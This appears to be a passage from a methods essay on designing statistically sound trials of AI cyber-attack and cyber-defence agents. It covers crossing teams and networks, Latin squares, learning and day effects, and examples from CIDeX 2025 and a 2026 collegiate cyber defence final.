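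Learning also lowers the agent's average score. With a 15-point drop, the average of two matches is 7.5 points below what the agent would score against a team that had never seen it, and recruiting more teams doesn't change that. The worst affected of the earlier plans is the one for a single named network, where twenty teams met each agent twice and the calculated standard error was only 3.5 points.

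For the same 200 units, 24 teams could face each agent once, with half of them facing agent B first. Both agents' scores would still be 7.5 points too low, but the gap between them would be unbiased, with a standard error of 4.6 points. The planner could also estimate the learning effect from the difference between first and second matches and add half of it back to each score, giving each corrected score a standard error of 4.4 points. This correction assumes that teams learn as much from one agent as from the other. Using thirty teams that play one match each, fifteen against each agent, would avoid that assumption. Each score would then have a standard error of 4.8 points, but the standard error of the gap would rise to 6.8 points.

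### One visit to each network

The plan for claims about teams and networks in general had six teams, five scenarios and one run of each match. With two agents, every team defends every network twice, even though each match is run only once. The planner can avoid this by sending only one agent against each pairing of team and network. Six teams and six scenarios give 36 pairings, so each agent gets 18, with three against each team and three on each network.

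| Plan | Matches per team | Cost | Standard error of a score | Error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 teams, 5 scenarios, both agents in every pairing | 10 | 190 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 6 teams, 6 scenarios, one agent in each pairing | 6 | 186 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The money saved on matches pays for the sixth scenario. The comparison between agents is slightly less precise because the agents no longer share pairings, so the team-by-scenario effects don't cancel. But the first plan's error estimates don't account for learning. If a second visit lowers the score by 15 points, that plan also underestimates both agents' scores by 7.5 points.

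With one visit per pairing, the analyst can't separate σ²(r) from σ²(ds) and σ²(ads). A planner who has already ruled out reruns can still use the combined estimate.

### Balancing the order

Even if every network is new to them, teams still get used to the monitoring tools and to each agent's habits over the day. Suppose the agents' scores fall by 4 points from each match to the next. If every team met agent A in its first two matches and agent B in its last two, B would look 8 points worse compared with A than it is.

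A Latin square is a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. The one below sets the order in which each of four teams defends four networks, and each letter shows which agent attacks.

| Team | Match 1 | Match 2 | Match 3 | Match 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital, A | Bank, B | Factory, B | Port, A |
| 2 | Bank, B | Port, A | Hospital, A | Factory, B |
| 3 | Port, B | Factory, A | Bank, A | Hospital, B |
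| 4 | Factory, A | Hospital, B | Port, B | Bank, A |

Each agent has two matches against every team, two on every network and two in every column. Every team meets the agents in the order A, B, B, A or the reverse, so a steady rise or fall over a team's four matches cancels when the agents are compared. Each network also immediately follows every other network exactly once, which makes this a Williams square.

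With the invented components, these 16 matches estimate the gap between the agents with a typical error of 11.2 points. Running both agents against every pairing would take 32 matches and reduce the error only to 9.4 points. That figure doesn't account for what the teams learn on their second visits.

The square is a poor G study, however. TIBCO's *Nested Designs and Latin Squares*, a page from a statistics software manual, warns that such designs can estimate only main effects, which here are the average differences between agents, teams, networks and positions in the order. Estimating these leaves only five independent comparisons, which mix all the interactions with chance variation. Four more teams playing the same square with the agents swapped would allow rough estimates of σ²(ad) and σ²(as), but σ²(ds) and σ²(ads) would still be mixed with chance variation.

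BYU-Idaho's *Latin Square*, a set of course notes, cautions that learning and fatigue can still cause problems if they carry over from one treatment to the next. Balancing removes the average effect of a match's position, but a noisy agent may teach defenders more than a quiet one, and the next agent would then do worse. In the table, each agent follows the other agent four times and itself twice, so the planner can look for this pattern, though 16 matches would reveal only a large effect. For bigger trials, *Pairs of Latin Squares to Counterbalance Sequential Effects and Pairing of Conditions and Stimuli* describes how to balance immediate sequence effects and the pairing of conditions with stimuli at the same time. In a cyber trial, the conditions would be agents and the stimuli would be networks.

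### Teams that defend their own networks

Security staff may be available only to defend their own employer's network, so scenarios are nested in teams. If each employer supplies several networks, the analyst can still estimate σ²(d) and σ²(ad), but can't separate the scenario component σ²(s) from σ²(ds), or σ²(as) from σ²(ads). Without reruns, σ²(as) and σ²(ads) are also mixed with chance variation.

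If each employer supplies only one network, teams and scenarios are what Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls "completely confounded", because choosing one also fixes the other. In the invented example, σ²(d), σ²(s) and σ²(ds) merge into 220. Their interactions with the agent merge into 140, and chance adds 200, so with n organisations

σ²(Δ) = (220 + 140 + 200)/n = 560/n

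Seven organisations, each attacked once by each agent, would cost 189 units at the earlier prices and give a standard error of 8.9 points, compared with 8.0 for the plan with 36 pairings. That is a small loss of precision for a trial that requires no travel. The merged figures are also enough to decide how many more organisations to recruit, because each one comes with its own team and network.

But they can't show whether a ministry should spend money on training staff or on rebuilding networks. The calculation may also be wrong for staff defending their own systems, who know them better than visiting teams would and will probably hold the agents to lower scores. Each team still faces two attacks on the same network, so about half the teams should face agent B first.

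### Shared scenarios at CIDeX 2025

A partly crossed plan gives all teams some scenarios in common and varies the rest. The Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) 2025 in Singapore, described in *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026), had this layout. Six defender teams each faced three attack scenarios over three days. All six faced the same two scenarios written by human experts. The third came from AEGIS, a system that uses language models to find working attacks on a network. Teams 1–3 faced one AEGIS scenario and teams 4–6 another, because the three-day format left room for only one per team.

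If one agent had carried out the attacks and organisers had scored each match, the two common scenarios would form a small crossed G study. An analyst could then estimate how much teams and scenarios vary, but could not separate the team-by-scenario interaction from chance. On the third scenario, any difference between the two groups could come from the attacks or from the teams. Tung and colleagues acknowledge this problem and found no significant sign that it affected their results, but say that the test had limited power.

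The common scenarios can help only slightly to separate the two explanations. With the invented components, the difference between the groups' averages on the third scenario would typically miss the real difference in scenario difficulty by 15.3 points. Subtracting the groups' difference on the common scenarios would raise this error to 16.1 points, because luck affects the common matches too. The best partial adjustment would reduce it to 14.4 points. A planner who wants to compare the extra scenarios needs more teams in each group.

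Seventy-five participants filled in a questionnaire rating each scenario they had faced for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The average ratings of human-written and AEGIS scenarios differed by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers used a Williams square to vary the order of the questionnaire, but this couldn't cancel out the effects of anything the teams had learned during the exercise. Each person's three ratings were so alike that the 225 ratings carried about as much information as 87 independent ones. The result is good evidence about these four scenarios, but two of each kind are too few to show that AEGIS scenarios in general match human-written ones.

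For a planner, the more useful finding may be that AEGIS cut the work of writing attacks from months to days. Experts needed up to 30 person-months to write two attack paths for the exercise. Producing new scenarios faster would make it much easier to avoid ever repeating one. However, the AEGIS attacks compromised three or four machines each, compared with 11 and 28 for the human-written ones. They also ran on one exercise network, so a planner would gain new attacks more than new networks.

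### Different attackers at the 2026 collegiate final

The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that ten student teams and one team of Claude agents each defended a network at the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in April 2026. The AI team came seventh of the 11. Two attackers targeted the AI team while their colleagues targeted the students.

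*Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (Qweary, 2026), a blog post by one of the attackers, describes the general layout: about 30 attackers, with two to four assigned to each team and very few attacks on other teams. Attackers were therefore nested in defender teams, so a high score could mean a strong defence or a weak attack. If groups of attackers vary as much as defender teams do in the invented example, with a variance of 60, this alone adds a typical error of 11 points to the gap between two teams. A longer contest with the same assignments wouldn't reduce that error. The AI team's seventh place is therefore weak evidence that it defended better or worse than the student teams ranked near it.

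The western regional final a month earlier was closer to a crossed design. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) reports that attackers there worked across all nine teams and that the AI team came fifth. But the attackers' leader sometimes asked for more or less pressure on particular teams, and the AI team was excused from several physical devices it couldn't connect to. Anthropic reports a similar imbalance at a 2025 qualifying round, where attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams. A trial with an AI attacker can avoid uneven pressure more easily, since the organisers can give the agent the same instructions and budget against every team.

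In the national final, the team that Qweary attacked had much stronger firewalls on the second day, but Qweary had also rewritten the attacking AI agents' instructions overnight. Because the attacker had changed too, the difference between the two days' scores can't be used to measure how much the defenders learned.

### The day as a hidden facet

Most exercises take place once, so the occasion is a facet with a single level, and its effects are mixed into the other variance components. Educational researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s with performance assessments, in which students do a practical task instead of answering test questions.

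In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993), 26 students did two science investigations, one on absorbent paper towels and one on the habits of sow bugs, in May and again in October. Differences between students that held across tasks and occasions made up only 4% of the variance. Strengths on a particular task made up 32%, and strengths on a particular task on a particular occasion made up 59%. A student might do better on paper towels in May and on sow bugs in October, but the component for students having good or bad days overall was about zero.

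If the study had covered only one occasion, the 32% and the 59% would have merged into a single 91% component, which a researcher would probably have read as stable talent for particular tasks. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up by the same research group, explains why the distinction matters. Test designers had hoped to reduce error by sorting tasks into similar groups, but grouping doesn't reduce variation that changes from one occasion to the next.

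In a cyber trial, a team may do poorly on the hospital network because it is weak on such networks, or because the member who knows them best slept badly. If the trial runs on only one day, the team-by-scenario variance, σ²(ds), includes both effects. Making the networks more alike would reduce only the first.

The students' results also favour new tasks over repeats. If we ignore the raters, who added very little error, the error variance is 0.63 divided by the number of tasks, plus 1.16 divided by the product of the numbers of tasks and occasions. This gives 0.45 for four tasks done once each, compared with 0.61 for two tasks done twice each. A planner who suspects large day-to-day variation therefore still has reason to prefer a new network to repeating an old one.

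These percentages are rough, since they come from two tasks, two occasions and a small group who nearly all scored well. But Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, reports the same pattern in several science studies. *On the Stability of Performance Assessments* (1993) gives a likely reason, which is that students tended to use different procedures when they repeated an investigation. It retested 29 students on three investigations after five months, and generalizability across occasions was only about 0.5. Brennan warns against drawing general conclusions from so few studies, and says there are few because of their cost and because real exams rarely test anyone twice.

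Some events affect every team at once. At the collegiate final, malware the attackers had placed on all the networks brought down services for almost every team. In a trial of AI attackers, a shared event like this mostly cancels out when the planner compares two agents tested on the same day, but it still affects each agent's own score. If days typically shift all scores by 5 points, the standard error of the plan with 36 pairings rises from 8.0 to 9.5 points. Spreading the matches evenly over two days would lower it to 8.8.

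If a second exercise uses new teams and new networks, any difference from the first could come from the teams, the networks or the day, so the exercise can't show how much days matter. Brennan makes this point about essay tests that each use a single question, where averaging many such studies still leaves the effects mixed together. A small extra study that crosses the missing facet, here days, with the others would help. A cyber planner could bring two of the six teams back a month later, along with two new teams, and give all four the same new networks. If that is impossible, Brennan recommends reporting the range of error that the unknown component could produce.

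### Which defenders, and which agent?

Crossing and balancing can't correct for who agreed to take part. Each team at the collegiate final had won a regional contest. In UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026), one team's captain describes countless practice sessions and mock competitions, and a list of actions prepared for the first moments at the keyboard.

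If such keen volunteers hold an agent 10 points below what it would score against typical organisations, recruiting sixty of these teams instead of six will not correct the error. A better approach is to list the organisations the claim should cover, invite a random sample and record who declines. The planner can also recruit separately from large and small organisations and weight the results by how common each kind is. If only keen volunteers take part, the claim should be limited to them. It should also state what tools they had, since the student teams at the western regional, for example, each received $100 in Claude credit.

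An agent can change during a trial too. Anthropic considers a few days too short to improve a model, but notes that its staff can try new prompts during a contest. It also replaced an outdated tool between two contests in 2025. Claude came 10th of 28 teams in the first and sixth of nine in the second, but both the agent and its opponents had changed. At the western regional, Qweary found that agents performed worse when they accessed the same model through one route rather than another, because their instruction files no longer loaded automatically.

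Freezing the model version, prompts and tools prevents most of this, and the daily undefended check that Nyberg and colleagues adopted can help catch the rest. If a company updates agent A's model halfway through the Latin square, the planner can use agent B's change over the same matches to estimate how much the teams learned, and subtract that from A's change. With 16 matches, the difference has a typical error of more than 16 points, so it would reveal only a drastic update. If the company can't keep a version fixed, the planner should report the result as a measure of the service the company offered that week.
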